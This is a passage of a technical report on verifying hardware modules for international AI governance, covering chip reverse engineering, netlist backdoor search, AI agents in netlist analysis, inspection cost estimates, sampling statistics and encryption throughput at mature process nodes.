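
### Published work at 40 nm and beyond

In the RESEC project, the chipmaker Infineon worked with the Technical University of Munich, Fraunhofer institutes and the equipment maker Raith on a complete reverse-engineering process for chips at 40 nm and below. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (Lippmann, Bette and colleagues) demonstrates the process on a design containing experimental trojans. *Multi-Partner Project* (Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, 2025) reports further advances in sample preparation, image recognition and netlist analysis.

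The project built on earlier work by several of the same researchers. *Integrated flow for reverse engineering of nanoscale technologies* (2019) covers chips at 45 nm and below. It measures the error between a recovered layout and the file the factory had used, which the researchers describe as a first. They also extracted the circuit of an encryption block and divided it into parts. In *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020), they located the encryption module within the recovered circuit. These results support the view that layout recovery is possible towards the lower end of the mature range. They are less informative about how long a full inspection takes. Gehrmann and colleagues say only that sample preparation and imaging can take weeks to months.

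The wider literature is patchy. Of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 87 deal with recovering circuits from ordinary chips. Only four of the 40 papers that give a usable process node cover 22 nm or below. Another 39 don't give the node, so coverage could be somewhat wider than it appears.

The 187 papers came with 30 sets of published tools, images or other material, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results for only seven. All the tools they could obtain ran. Most failures came from missing test images, netlists or scoring programs, so they don't show that the methods are wrong. But two rival states need results that each can repeat on its own equipment. Only 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations published such material, and export rules may restrict the sharing of inspection software. States negotiating over a module would have to agree on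 shared tools and test data as well as on the chip.

### Searching a netlist for backdoors

If the module's source code is public, auditors can look for backdoors there and then check that the netlist matches it. They still need to analyse the netlist directly if part of the module, such as a bought-in memory controller, comes without source code.

A netlist doesn't mark where one block ends and the next begins, so analysts start by dividing the gates into groups. For example, the 32 flip-flops of a 32-bit register usually share control signals and have similar logic feeding their inputs. Software then compares each group with a library of known blocks, such as adders and counters, and can prove a match mathematically.

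Control logic needs a different approach because it is often a state machine, a circuit that moves through a fixed set of steps. Its next step depends on its current one, so its wires form a loop. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source program that finds these loops and works out which states the circuit can reach. Each added flip-flop doubles the number of possible states, so ten flip-flops have at most 1,024 states, but forty can have more than a trillion. In real designs, feedback can also join the control logic and the data-processing logic into one huge loop, and methods that look for a small, separate loop then fail.

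Once software has recovered the blocks and control steps, someone has to work out what the circuit is for and whether anything in it has no legitimate purpose. Karadağ and colleagues found only manual methods for this step. They also found that almost all netlist-analysis algorithms need an error-free netlist, which blind recovery from images is unlikely to produce.

Some of this work grows in direct proportion to the number of gates, but the effort of checking how blocks interact grows faster. A circuit with 50 blocks has 1,225 pairs of blocks, and one with 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Moving the circuit to an older process doesn't reduce either number.

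### How much of the work AI can do

AI has already removed a good deal of the manual work in image recognition. Analysts often had to label part of every layer of every new chip by hand, then train or tune software on those labels. Gehrmann and colleagues trained their model once, in 69 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, and designed it to work on new chips without further training. But the error rate is higher on unfamiliar chips, so they need more corrections, and Karadağ and colleagues expect some manual correction to remain unavoidable.

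Progress in netlist analysis has been faster, and most of it came after Karadağ and colleagues finished their literature search in December 2025. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a written specification and a small design of 2,072 cells with eight planted defects. To pass, an agent had to produce a test that exposed each defect. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in three of five valid runs starting from the netlist and in two of four starting from a layout file without names, with median times of 25 and 37 minutes respectively. The agent was not given an extraction program, so it wrote its own.

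In a separate case study, an agent took less than ten minutes to turn the layout of a 7 nm accelerator block into source code that matched the original's behaviour at every clock tick. In that time, it also found that some wires had no driver, traced the problem to a metal layer it had left out, and corrected the mistake.

The agents worked from clean layout files, not microscope images with dust and misread vias. They also knew that there were eight defects, whereas an inspector doesn't know whether there is a backdoor at all. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the task, the agent spent only 2% of its actions analysing the netlist, down from 33%. Instead, it wrote a model from the specification and compared it with the netlist in simulation. Its pass rate did not clearly change.

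Simulation is good at finding ordinary defects but poor at finding a backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit value. Testing every value at a billion tries per second would take 585 years, so an agent that searches for backdoors has to read the circuit's structure or prove properties of the circuit. Inspectors may also need a special arrangement with the AI company, since safety filters stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on these tasks.

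*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) presents LOCA, a method that cuts a netlist into cones and has a separate AI agent rewrite each one as readable code. A conventional program then either proves that the code matches the gates or returns an input for which they differ, in which case the agent tries again. A word-for-word copy of the gates would pass this check, so the researchers also required the code to be more compact. LOCA succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and design, compared with 6 of 21 when the model received the whole netlist at once.

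This division of labour suits states that don't trust each other's AI. Either side can use any model to produce the readable code, and the other side only has to trust the program that checks the proof. People or other AI systems still have to read the code and decide whether it contains a backdoor.

### Code in on-chip memory

If a module contains a small processor, its behaviour also depends on the program in its memory. Botero and colleagues include stored data and firmware among the things reverse engineering aims to recover. How inspectors can read them depends on the type of memory.

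In mask ROM, the factory builds the program into the chip, for instance by placing a via for a 1 and leaving it out for a 0. Images of the right layer show every bit. A 64-kilobyte program has 524,288 bits, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would give about 52 wrong bits, and comparing the result with the published program would locate them all. Some ROMs store their bits in the doping instead, which ordinary images don't show. The parties could avoid this problem by specifying a ROM that uses vias or metal.

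Flash memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in an insulated layer, so its physical structures look the same whatever program it holds. Delayering can also destroy the charge. Inspectors would have to read the memory electrically before taking the chip apart, and trust the chip's readout circuit until they had inspected it. Anyone with write access can also change the program later or put a different one on each device, so finding nothing wrong in a sample of devices is weak evidence about the others. Mask ROM, by contrast, has the same contents on every chip made from the same masks.

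A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has the same weakness for its entire circuit. It is a general-purpose chip that loads its circuit from a configuration file, usually each time it starts, so pictures of the silicon show the blank array but not the loaded circuit. Manufacturers generally don't publish the file format, and Karadağ and colleagues report that open-source projects to decode such files are still incomplete. FPGAs are convenient for prototypes, but a module meant for full inspection should have its logic and program fixed in the silicon. If each module needs its own secret key, it will still need some writable storage, which the parties can keep separate from anything the processor can run.

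## What full inspection would take for a small module and for an AI accelerator

The studies described so far each cover one step of an inspection, a few layers, or a small patch of a die. An estimate for a whole inspection has to combine measurements from different laboratories and fill the gaps with guesses. The estimates below do this for a verification module of one million cells at 90 or 130 nm, the same module at 28 nm, and an AI accelerator. They assume that inspectors have the layout file and the source code in all three cases.

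### Three chips, one budget

The accelerator is Nvidia's H100, from 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives its transistor count as 80 billion. The budget takes its area figure, 820 mm², from a cooling calculation in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that size for a GPU die. Nvidia's newer accelerators are larger, so these figures are low for a current one.

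A NAND gate has four transistors and a flip-flop has about twenty. If the module's cells average eight, which is a guess, the module has 8 million transistors, one ten-thousandth as many as the H100.

| | Module at 90 or 130 nm | Same module at 28 nm | H100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 8.1 or 16.9 mm² | 0.8 mm² | 820 mm² | Calculated for the module, assumed for the H100 |
| Layers to image | 16 | 24 | 36 | Counts from a 130 nm and a 45 nm chip; guess for the H100 |
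| Samples used up | 2–3 | 2–5 | 3–10 | Guess |
| Preparation (operator hours) | 32–192 | 96–960 | 1,080–14,400 | Guess |
| Scanning with one beam | 100–1,200 hours | 150–1,800 hours | 50–470 years | Calculated; upper module figures scaled from a measurement |
| Computing | 26–34 hours | about 165 hours | 31,000–295,000 hours | Scaled from measurements |
| Review (analyst hours) | 5–180 | 5–180 | 28,000–1.7 million | Partly measured error rates, guessed time per alarm |
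| Design analysis (expert hours) | 500–5,000 | 500–5,000 | 50,000 or more | Guess |

**Preparation** time is the least certain part of the budget. It might take an operator 1 to 4 hours per layer at 90 or 130 nm, 2 to 8 at 28 nm and 10 to 40 on the H100. These guesses are multiplied by the number of layers and samples. If each layer has a 95% chance of success, as in the earlier illustration, two samples yield a complete set of 16 layers 96% of the time. The ranges allow for more failures than that.

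The **scanning** estimates are better supported. The lower figures for the module come from the imaging formula plus stage delays, assuming 5 pixels per feature, a dwell time of 1 µs and half the layers twice as coarse as the rest. The upper figures assume that every layer takes 75 hours per million cells, as one layer of Puschner and colleagues' 90 nm chip did. The H100's 36 layers are 17 of wiring, 16 of vias, and one each of contacts, gates and active silicon. Its lower figures assume 3 nm pixels on the lowest 12 layers and 10 nm pixels on the others, while its upper figures assume 1 nm and 3 nm. At 1 nm, a single beam would take 32 years to scan one layer of the H100. A microscope with 91 beams would need between seven months and five years for all 36 layers, if it could resolve the features.

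**Computing** includes aligning the tiles and, for the module, locating the vias. It can run while the microscope is working, so it adds little to the total time. A thousand graphics processors could align even the H100's images, which total between 1.6 and 15 petabytes, in less than two weeks.

**Review** time depends on how often the software misreads a wire or via. Assuming ten wires or vias per cell and ten seconds per alarm, reviewing the module would take about three hours at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and 172 hours at 0.62%, Gehrmann and colleagues' figure for familiar chips. At their 5.53% for unfamiliar chips, it would take more than 1,500 hours. Checking the reference cells would add a few hours. Under the same assumptions, the H100 would take up to 860 working years, though its memory arrays are so regular that software could probably clear many of the alarms.

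There is almost no data on how long **design analysis** takes. The AI agents that Zhou and colleagues tested took 25 to 37 minutes on a design of 2,072 cells. If effort grew in proportion to cell count, a million cells would take 200 to 300 hours, but effort probably grows faster than that, and the agents passed only about half their runs. An accelerator has 10,000 times as many transistors as the small module but repeats the same blocks many times, so the assumption in the table is that it takes only 100 times the work.

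With one operator, one analyst and one single-beam microscope, the physical inspection would take between two weeks and four months at 90 nm, and between one and nine months at 28 nm. Design analysis can start before the factory has made any chips.

Converting these hours into money requires more guesses. At $200 per hour for a single-beam microscope, $1,000 for a 91-beam one and $150 for a specialist, one physical inspection of the module would cost $25,000 to $300,000 at 90 nm and $45,000 to $530,000 at 28 nm. One inspection of the H100 would cost $9 million to $300 million. Analysing the module's design would add $75,000 to $750,000 at either node, which could exceed the cost of the laboratory work.

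### How much of this the older process saves

The module is easier to inspect than the H100 because its circuit is smaller and its features are larger. To separate these two effects, suppose the factory made the module on the H100's process. At the H100's density, it would cover about 0.08 mm², and scanning it would take 44 to 410 hours. By the same formula, scanning the module at 90 nm takes 86 to 137 hours, not counting stage delays.

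Moving the module to the older process therefore makes scanning take anywhere from three times as long to one-fifth as long, whereas shrinking the circuit cuts scanning time by a factor of 10,000.

In the table, scanning takes 50% longer at 28 nm than at 90 nm, but only because the budget gives the 28 nm chip 24 layers instead of 16. The parties could remove most of that difference by ordering a 28 nm chip with fewer wiring layers. Computing takes five or six times as long at 28 nm, though it is cheap at either node. Preparation takes three to five times as long, and that difference comes entirely from the guesses.

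Thinner layers and smaller features make delayering harder, so using an older process would probably save inspection effort, but how much is unknown. Before choosing a process, two governments could have a laboratory take apart ten dies of the same design at each node and record the hours and losses.

### From one chip to a whole order

A full inspection covers only the chips that the laboratory destroys. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that no known method can prove two chips identical, so inspectors have to reason statistically about the rest of the order.

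Suppose a share *f* of the chips carries an alteration and inspectors pick *n* at random. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one altered chip with confidence *c*, they need

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of chips altered | Samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares, this is close to 3/*f*. The size of the order hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If an inspection finds an alteration only with probability *d*, the inspectors should replace *f* with *f* × *d*. For example, if inspections miss half of all alterations, the required sample rises from 299 to 598.

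299 full inspections of the 90 nm module would take 3 to 41 years on a single-beam microscope. A 91-beam machine could do all the scanning in about 19 days at the rate calculated earlier. Preparation would then become the bottleneck, taking operators almost 4,800 hours even at one hour per layer. It would be less work to inspect a few chips in full, image only the transistor layer of a larger sample, and check every module with infrared light.

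The parties may not need 95% confidence. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography in which the cheater has to stay hidden, and so holds back if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If 1% of chips are bad, 50 samples find one about 39% of the time, which may be enough to deter a state with a lot to lose. Ansari likewise argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection against it.

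According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an attacker would need a large number of compromised devices to secretly develop a model in breach of the rules, but might need only one to smuggle out a powerful model. Sampling gives almost no protection against a single bad chip among a million, so the parties have to limit the damage one module can do, for example by restricting how much data it can send.

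### When one sample is enough

If the alteration is in the masks, one good inspection should find it, so this case takes inspectors the least effort. It is also attractive to an attacker who controls the factory, because it requires no secret handling of individual chips.

Small chips complicate inspection because a mask holds many copies of them. Common exposure machines print a field of up to 26 by 33 mm at a time, which has room for roughly 100 copies of the 90 nm module or 900 of the 28 nm version. An attacker could alter only one of those copies, and then only one chip in 100 or 900 would be bad.

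Inspectors can deal with this by taking an uncut wafer, which contains every copy in a known position. They inspect one die in full and compare the others with it. They could also insist on masks with fewer copies, which makes each chip a little more expensive. A larger die at an older node also helps, because fewer copies fit on each mask.

One sample is also not enough if the factory has a second set of masks, changes the doping on some wafers, or swaps chips after production. The defence against these is to inspect chips picked at random from the whole order.

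A second sample also helps identify the cause of an anomaly. A via missing from one chip may be the result of dust, a manufacturing defect or sabotage, but if the same via is missing from a second chip, the cause is almost certainly in the mask or the layout file. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that an agreement can collapse if the inspecting side treats every fault as cheating. The parties should therefore agree in advance how many repeat inspections a suspicious finding triggers.

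### Who picks the samples, and what happens to the rest

The inspecting side has to choose the samples, and only after the factory has finished the batch, because a factory that knew the choice in advance could make only those chips clean. With a shared module, both states inspect, so each needs to draw its own sample.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also proposes sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen test facilities and giving each customer a random mix of devices. Someone who slipped in a bad batch could not then predict where to buy it. A party other than the manufacturer would run electrical tests on every chip.

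The sampling result applies only to chips that nobody has changed or replaced since. The same proposal calls for tamper-evident packaging for chips moving between facilities, cameras, background checks for staff and a representative of each major bloc on site. Factory machines could even be set up to make no other design without the consent of the international body's representative.

Inspectors also need to recognise each chip again later. *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses registers of AI chips that rely on a secret key in each chip, but notes serious open questions about how secure such keys are. If occasional visits are enough, inspectors could identify chips using adhesive glitter and a photograph, since the glitter's random pattern is hard to copy. The same method would suit verification modules.

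The modules have to stay in custody at least as long as the inspection lasts, which by the budget above could mean months in sealed storage. The alternative is to install them straight away and accept that a bad result will come late. Inspectors can also remove modules from service at random and take them to a laboratory. This would catch a module swapped after delivery, which factory samples cannot do.

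Inspectors have to image every layer of a revised chip. If the revision changes only the wiring, the factory can reuse the masks for the transistors, but inspectors can't rely on the factory's claim that it did. Design analysis takes less time than before, because inspectors need to study only what has changed.

The flexHEG proposals, which describe the guarantee processors mentioned earlier, would avoid many revisions by putting the rules in firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor accept an update only if enough of the parties have signed it, and that chips might have to install an update every three months. The silicon could then stay the same for years, but part of the module's behaviour would depend on writable memory, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the circuits that check the signatures.

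### More copies, more microscopes

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed up the delayering and scanning of a random sample, which might otherwise be too slow to find a trojan in time. Inspectors could scan several samples at once and use many beams on each layer. They could also use one copy of the chip for each layer, and delayer each copy down to a different layer. Baker and colleagues mention mask-writing machines with 260,000 beams as an indication of how many beams are possible.

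For the 90 nm module, this would mean 16 copies and 16 microscopes, each scanning one layer in 9 to 75 hours. The operator has to expose only one layer perfectly on each copy and can remove the layers above it more roughly. For the H100, with 36 copies and a 91-beam microscope for each, the slowest layer would take between two weeks and four months to scan.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all this would be expensive. Buying more microscopes would shorten the inspection without reducing the work, and the H100 would still need tens of thousands of hours of review. For a small module, a government could easily afford the extra microscopes. This weakens the argument for using an older process, since a state in a hurry can buy more microscopes instead.

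Their other suggestion is to scan only a known security component. If that component had a million cells and sat on the H100's die, scanning it would take the same 44 to 410 hours as scanning a separate module made on that process. The operator would only have to keep a tiny area flat. Patel and colleagues did this for nearly every layer at 45 nm, on an even smaller area.

The difficult part is checking how the component connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would have to confirm that the component works as part of the chip and is not a decoy. To do so, they would have to follow its wires into a die they haven't inspected.

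Some designs have no single component to scan. Ansari describes one with 10,000 security blocks spread across the accelerator, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks could have up to 400 million transistors, 50 times as many as the module, and inspectors would have to locate blocks across the whole die.

A separate module connects to the rest of the system only through the pins of its package, so inspectors can see everything that goes in and out. Petrie and colleagues prefer a separate chip partly for this reason. They say its main weakness is that someone could divert accelerators before a module is attached. Cryptographically pairing each accelerator with one module would prevent that, but it requires changing the accelerator, and the other side then has to trust that change.

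### What shared hardware has to satisfy

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes two ways to establish trust in a chip that both sides depend on. They can make it together under mutual supervision or inspect it afterwards. For the newest chips, joint production would expose trade secrets that companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and their governments, guard closely. Inspection afterwards does not appear technically feasible for chips this complex. The report concludes that a verification system should either solve the problem of joint production or keep the newest chips outside its trust boundary, the set of parts that must be trustworthy for the result to be reliable.

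Mature nodes are most valuable under this position, because a chip made on an older process might be allowed inside that boundary. The report claims reliable imaging only for single-layer chips with much larger features, and it calls for research into the practical limits. The 130 and 45 nm experiments described earlier suggest that the limit is well above a single layer, although they covered only parts of chips.

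The flexHEG proposals set out much the same requirements in more detail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* requires a device that has no deliberate flaws or backdoors for surveillance or control, and whose integrity third parties can verify. The device should also add no more than roughly 1–2% to the price of the accelerator in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support.

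Inspection would fit within those limits. If the parties order a million modules at 90 nm, fully inspecting 299 of them at $25,000 to $300,000 each would add about $7 to $90 to the cost of every module. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so the inspections would add at most 0.3% to that price. Fully inspecting 299 H100s would cost between $2.7 billion and $90 billion.

If the parties can't agree on one processor, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two. Each bloc would supply its own processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side would need to inspect the other's processor, because a backdoor in one chip would produce a mismatch. The parties would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it.

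Petrie and colleagues describe a variant with three processors and a two-thirds vote, which could keep working if one failed. They caution that using more suppliers may also raise the chance that one bad processor sabotages the accelerator. In either version, the processors could be made on a modern process. Only the comparison circuit would need full inspection, and it could be far smaller than a million cells. An old process would suit it well, although a circuit that small would be quick to scan on almost any process.

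Petrie and colleagues also consider FPGAs, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The parties could also load different but equivalent versions of the circuit, so that a factory couldn't predict where the sensitive logic would be. Doing so would reduce the need to find every trojan, but the parties would have to verify the file loaded on every device.

### Keeping the chips separate

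Cankaya rejects the idea of a shared chip and recommends that researchers give it very low priority. In Cankaya's alternative, each state relies only on processors made in its own country. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which copies a light signal and can be little more than two glass fibres fused together.

The inspecting state supplies a device that reads the data centre's network traffic and computes hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the data. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends out. The owner recomputes the hashes from a stored copy of the traffic and so confirms that the device sends out nothing but hashes.

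Hidden messages could still travel in the timing or wavelength of the light, so the owner's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back before passing it on. A second splitter returns a copy to the inspecting state's device, which checks that the owner hasn't altered the hashes.

Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data in an isolated room inside the data centre. Computers from both sides rerun the work there and compare results, and only an agreed verdict leaves the room.

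Cankaya's list of things to distrust "even if inspected" includes any processor that the relying state did not make itself, because of dopant trojans and the long failure to agree on shared electronics in nuclear arms control. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and add that physical access to data centres can often replace technical mechanisms that don't exist yet.

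On this view, the budgeted two weeks to four months of inspection would achieve very little, because no inspection could make a foreign chip trustworthy enough. That seems too strong for a small module. Elsewhere in the system, Cankaya accepts random checks that might miss some cheating, because a covert attacker can't risk failing even once. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who has to hide a useful trojan in a small published design that several states will take apart. Inspection could still miss changes to the doping, which is the best reason not to let everything depend on one inspected chip.

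The separate-chip approach needs guards, cameras and control over every cable, as well as two sets of computers that can reproduce the original results exactly. A dishonest device can leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a fault, so the parties have to limit how many faults they tolerate. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and leaves several of these problems open.

Older processes would still matter under this approach because each state needs processors from a factory it trusts, and many states that can't make advanced chips could run or build an older production line. A state with no suitable factory could buy simple chips abroad and inspect samples itself. The laboratory work would cost about the same as for a shared module, but the state would have to convince only itself, and it could keep the design secret from its rival.

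## What a mature process costs in speed, power and bandwidth

A chip made on an older production line can perform any calculation a new chip can, but it will be larger and slower and will use more power. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) warn in *Verifiable ASICs* that trusted hardware might be orders of magnitude worse in performance or price than an advanced chip from an untrusted factory. How much this matters for a verification module depends on what the module does.

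### Losses by process node

Most entries in this table are rough estimates.

| | 180 nm | 130 nm | 90 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm | Recent process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND gates per mm² | 62,000 | 118,000 | 247,000 | 473,000 | 2.6 million | 24 million |
| Clock of a fast encryption circuit | 250 MHz | 330 MHz | 460 MHz | 610 MHz | 1,300 MHz | 1,700 MHz |
| Energy per operation, relative | 110 | 37 | 25 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
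| On-chip memory per mm² | 28 kB | 53 kB | 110 kB | 210 kB | 1.1 MB | 6 MB |
| Data rate of one external lane | 2.5 Gb/s | 3 Gb/s | 6 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 28 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s or more |

The gate densities are based on an assumed 500 feature squares per NAND gate, half the 1,000 assumed earlier for an average cell, except that the figure for the recent process is the H100's average. The clock speeds at 130, 28 and 7 nm come from the encryption circuits described below, with 7 nm as the recent process in that row. The other clock speeds follow the trend between 130 and 28 nm. The memory figures are based on an assumed 140 feature squares per bit at mature nodes and 0.021 µm² per bit at 5 nm, and exclude the circuits around the memory cells. The link rates are typical of commercial chips from each generation.

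Published scaling models agree on density at older nodes but not at newer ones. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) fits curves to data from Intel's factories. It estimates that a circuit's area shrinks by a factor of 8.3 from 130 to 45 nm, almost exactly the square of the ratio between the node names, and by a factor of 755 from 130 to 7 nm. *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance* (Stillmaker and Baas, 2017), which relies on simulations and an industry roadmap, gives 110 for 130 to 7 nm. The table implies a factor of about 200 between 130 nm and the H100, but the H100 figure covers a whole chip, not just tightly packed logic. The 755 is partly extrapolated because Intel's data stopped at 10 nm, but *DeepScaleTool* comes closer to the area savings that the chipmaker TSMC reported between 10 and 7 nm.

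Speed has improved much less than density at recent nodes. Sarangi and Baas estimate that the step from 10 to 7 nm cut delays by only 7.5%. They attribute the slowdown mainly to wiring, which has improved less than the transistors.

The energy needed to switch a wire is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Manufacturers used to lower the voltage with each generation, but transistors that switch at a lower voltage also leak more current when they are off, so the voltage now falls slowly. The energy row is calculated assuming 1.8 volts at 180 nm, 1.2 from 130 to 65 nm, 0.9 at 28 nm and 0.75 on a recent process, with capacitance proportional to the circuit's width.

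That method may understate the loss. It gives a factor of about 70 between 350 and 45 nm. Wahby and colleagues ran the same circuits through design software for both nodes and got factors of about 500 for an addition and 1,000 for a multiplication.

Within the mature range, moving to an older process reduces memory and logic density by similar factors. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes industry models that size both memory cells and logic gates as multiples of the squared half-pitch, which is half the repeat distance of the lowest wires. At the newest nodes, memory has shrunk more slowly than logic, because small random differences between transistors can stop a tiny memory cell from holding its bit. Moving from a recent process to 90 nm therefore reduces logic density by a factor of about 100 but memory density by a factor of only 55.

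The energy needed to send data between chips falls only modestly with a newer process, because the package, circuit board and cable don't shrink with the transistors. Wahby and colleagues estimate that sending a number to a neighbouring chip takes 1,100 picojoules at 350 nm and 600 at 45 nm. The data rate, however, depends on fast transistors. A lane that carries 100 Gb/s at two bits per symbol sends a new symbol every 20 picoseconds, which is less time than a 130 nm gate typically takes to switch.

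### Encrypting a 100 or 400 gigabit link

A module that has to encrypt all the traffic in one direction of a network link could use AES-GCM, a widely used standard that encrypts data in 128-bit blocks and computes a tag that reveals any later change. The encryption can process many blocks in parallel, but the tag calculation normally handles them one after another. In *High-speed Parallelized Hardware Implementation of GCM*, Satoh rearranged the tag calculation to process four blocks at once. This gave 102 Gb/s with 600,000 gates at 130 nm, or 162 Gb/s with 979,000 gates.

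*High-speed hardware architectures for authenticated encryption mode GCM* gives two smaller designs for the same node. CAST, which licenses ready-made circuit designs, lists comparable circuits at the newer 28 and 7 nm nodes. The areas below use the gate densities from the first table.

| Process | Rate per copy | Gates per copy | Copies for 100 Gb/s | Copies for 400 Gb/s | Gates for 400 Gb/s | Area for 400 Gb/s |
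|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm, smallest | 6.4 Gb/s | 73,000 | 16 | 63 | 4.6 million | 39 mm² |
| 130 nm, one block per tick | 42.7 Gb/s | 297,000 | 3 | 10 | 3.0 million | 25 mm² |
| 130 nm, four blocks per tick | 102 Gb/s | 600,000 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 million | 20 mm² |
| 28 nm | 166.4 Gb/s | 330,000 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 million | 0.4 mm² |
| 7 nm, double width | 435.2 Gb/s | 496,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 million | 0.02 mm² |

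Covering both directions doubles the number of copies, but the 130 nm version still fits on an ordinary die. If each gate uses 10 nanowatts per megahertz at 130 nm, the four copies of Satoh's smaller design draw about 5 W. The 28 nm version would draw about 1.5 W. For comparison, an H100 draws up to 700 W.

Circuit design can matter as much as the node. *Area-throughput trade-offs for fully pipelined 30 to 70 Gbits/s AES processors* (Hodjat and Verbauwhede, 2006) reports rates of up to 70 Gb/s at 180 nm, faster per copy than the 130 nm circuit that handles one block per tick. The 180 nm circuit reaches this speed by dividing the work into many short steps, and it only encrypts, without computing a tag.

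Hashing needs more copies of its circuit. In Cankaya's scheme, the owner recomputes every fingerprint that leaves the module to check that it contains no hidden message. The owner would need the secret key to recompute a GCM tag, and anyone with the key can construct different data with the same tag. The module therefore needs a hash without a key, such as SHA-256, which processes 512 bits in 64 rounds. At one round per tick, a circuit hashes 8 bits per tick, or about 2.6 Gb/s at 130 nm and 10.4 Gb/s at 28 nm. Copies can work on separate packets, so a 100 Gb/s link would need 38 copies at 130 nm or 10 at 28 nm, and a 400 Gb/s link would need 152 or 39. Each copy has roughly 20,000 gates, so 400 Gb/s takes about 3 million gates at 130 nm and 0.8 million at 28 nm.

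### What the extra copies do to inspection

Scan time for a given circuit barely depends on the node, but an older node has a slower clock and needs more gates to reach a given data rate, so the chip takes longer to inspect. At two gates per cell, the 400 Gb/s encryption circuit has 1.2 million cells at 130 nm and 0.5 million at 28 nm. By the earlier imaging formula, scanning takes about 164 hours at 130 nm and 102 hours at 28 nm, or 68 hours if the 28 nm chip has as few layers as the 130 nm chip. Easier delayering and cleaner images at the older node may make up for the longer scan.

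Identical copies reduce some of the work, because experts need to analyse only the design of one copy and the logic that distributes packets among them. Designers can lay out one copy and repeat it exactly, instead of letting the software arrange each one differently. Inspectors can then compare the copies' images with one another to spot a change to a single copy. They still have to scan every copy and compare one with the layout file, in case someone changed them all.

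Putting the copies on separate chips also saves scanning time. If four chips from the same masks share a 400-gigabit link, inspectors looking for altered masks need to scan only one chip with 600,000 gates instead of one with 2.4 million. Ordering more of these smaller chips doesn't increase the number of samples needed to find chips altered individually.

### Getting the data into the chip

The link is the bottleneck. A 400 gigabit connection typically uses four lanes of 100 Gb/s or eight of 50, and none of the mature chips in the table can receive either. At 130 nm, the module would need 134 lanes at 3 Gb/s, and a faster chip would have to receive the original signal and split it across them. A 28 nm chip can directly receive the 25 Gb/s lanes common on 100 gigabit links, which is a strong reason to prefer it to 90 nm.

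The inspecting state then has to trust the converter too. If the data centre's owner controls it, the converter could pass on only harmless traffic, and the module would hash a false record. Two converters from different makers would help, because the module could compare their outputs. Cankaya points out that on optical links, even the receiver needs a sophisticated digital signal processor to turn light into bits. Securing the supply chain of such a processor takes years, even for a state that doesn't have to convince anyone else.

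The amount of encryption hardware needed depends heavily on which link is tapped. Cankaya taps the frontend links, which carry requests and answers between servers and the outside. Baker and colleagues discuss taps on the backend links between accelerators, which are much faster and more sensitive to delay. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, counting both directions, which equals the capacity of 18 one-way 400 gigabit links. Encrypting that traffic would take 71 of Satoh's smaller circuits, with 43 million gates in total and an area of about 360 mm² at 130 nm. At 28 nm, it would take 44 circuits with 15 million gates in total. These would fit in 6 mm² but contain about seven times as many cells as the module in the inspection budget.

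Memory is not a constraint if the module processes data as it arrives. Storing one millisecond of traffic from a 400 gigabit link takes 50 MB, which would occupy over 900 mm² of chip area at 130 nm and about 45 mm² at 28 nm. A module that needs access to earlier traffic therefore needs external memory. It can use ordinary, uninspected memory chips if it encrypts the data and checks it for changes when reading it back.

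### Keeping the trusted part slow

A fast, uninspected chip could hash all the traffic while a slow, inspected one recomputes the hashes of a random sample. If the fast chip falsifies one hash in a thousand, 2,995 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false hash. At 1,500 bytes per packet, the sample is 4.5 MB, which a single SHA-256 circuit at 130 nm can hash in 14 milliseconds.

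The check works only if the fast chip has to commit to its hashes before it has any information about which ones the slow chip will test. The slow chip also has to get its copy of the packets from another source, because a fast chip that supplies both the hashes and the packets can falsify both so that they match.

Cankaya similarly divides the later analysis of the traffic. A minimal trusted device can check that both sides have signed a program, while faster hardware runs it. Cankaya cites an earlier prototype, SAFER PATH, in which a small trusted part supervised programs running on many untrusted processors. The prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it did not test the physical diversity that its security model requires.

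### Checking a proof instead of repeating the work

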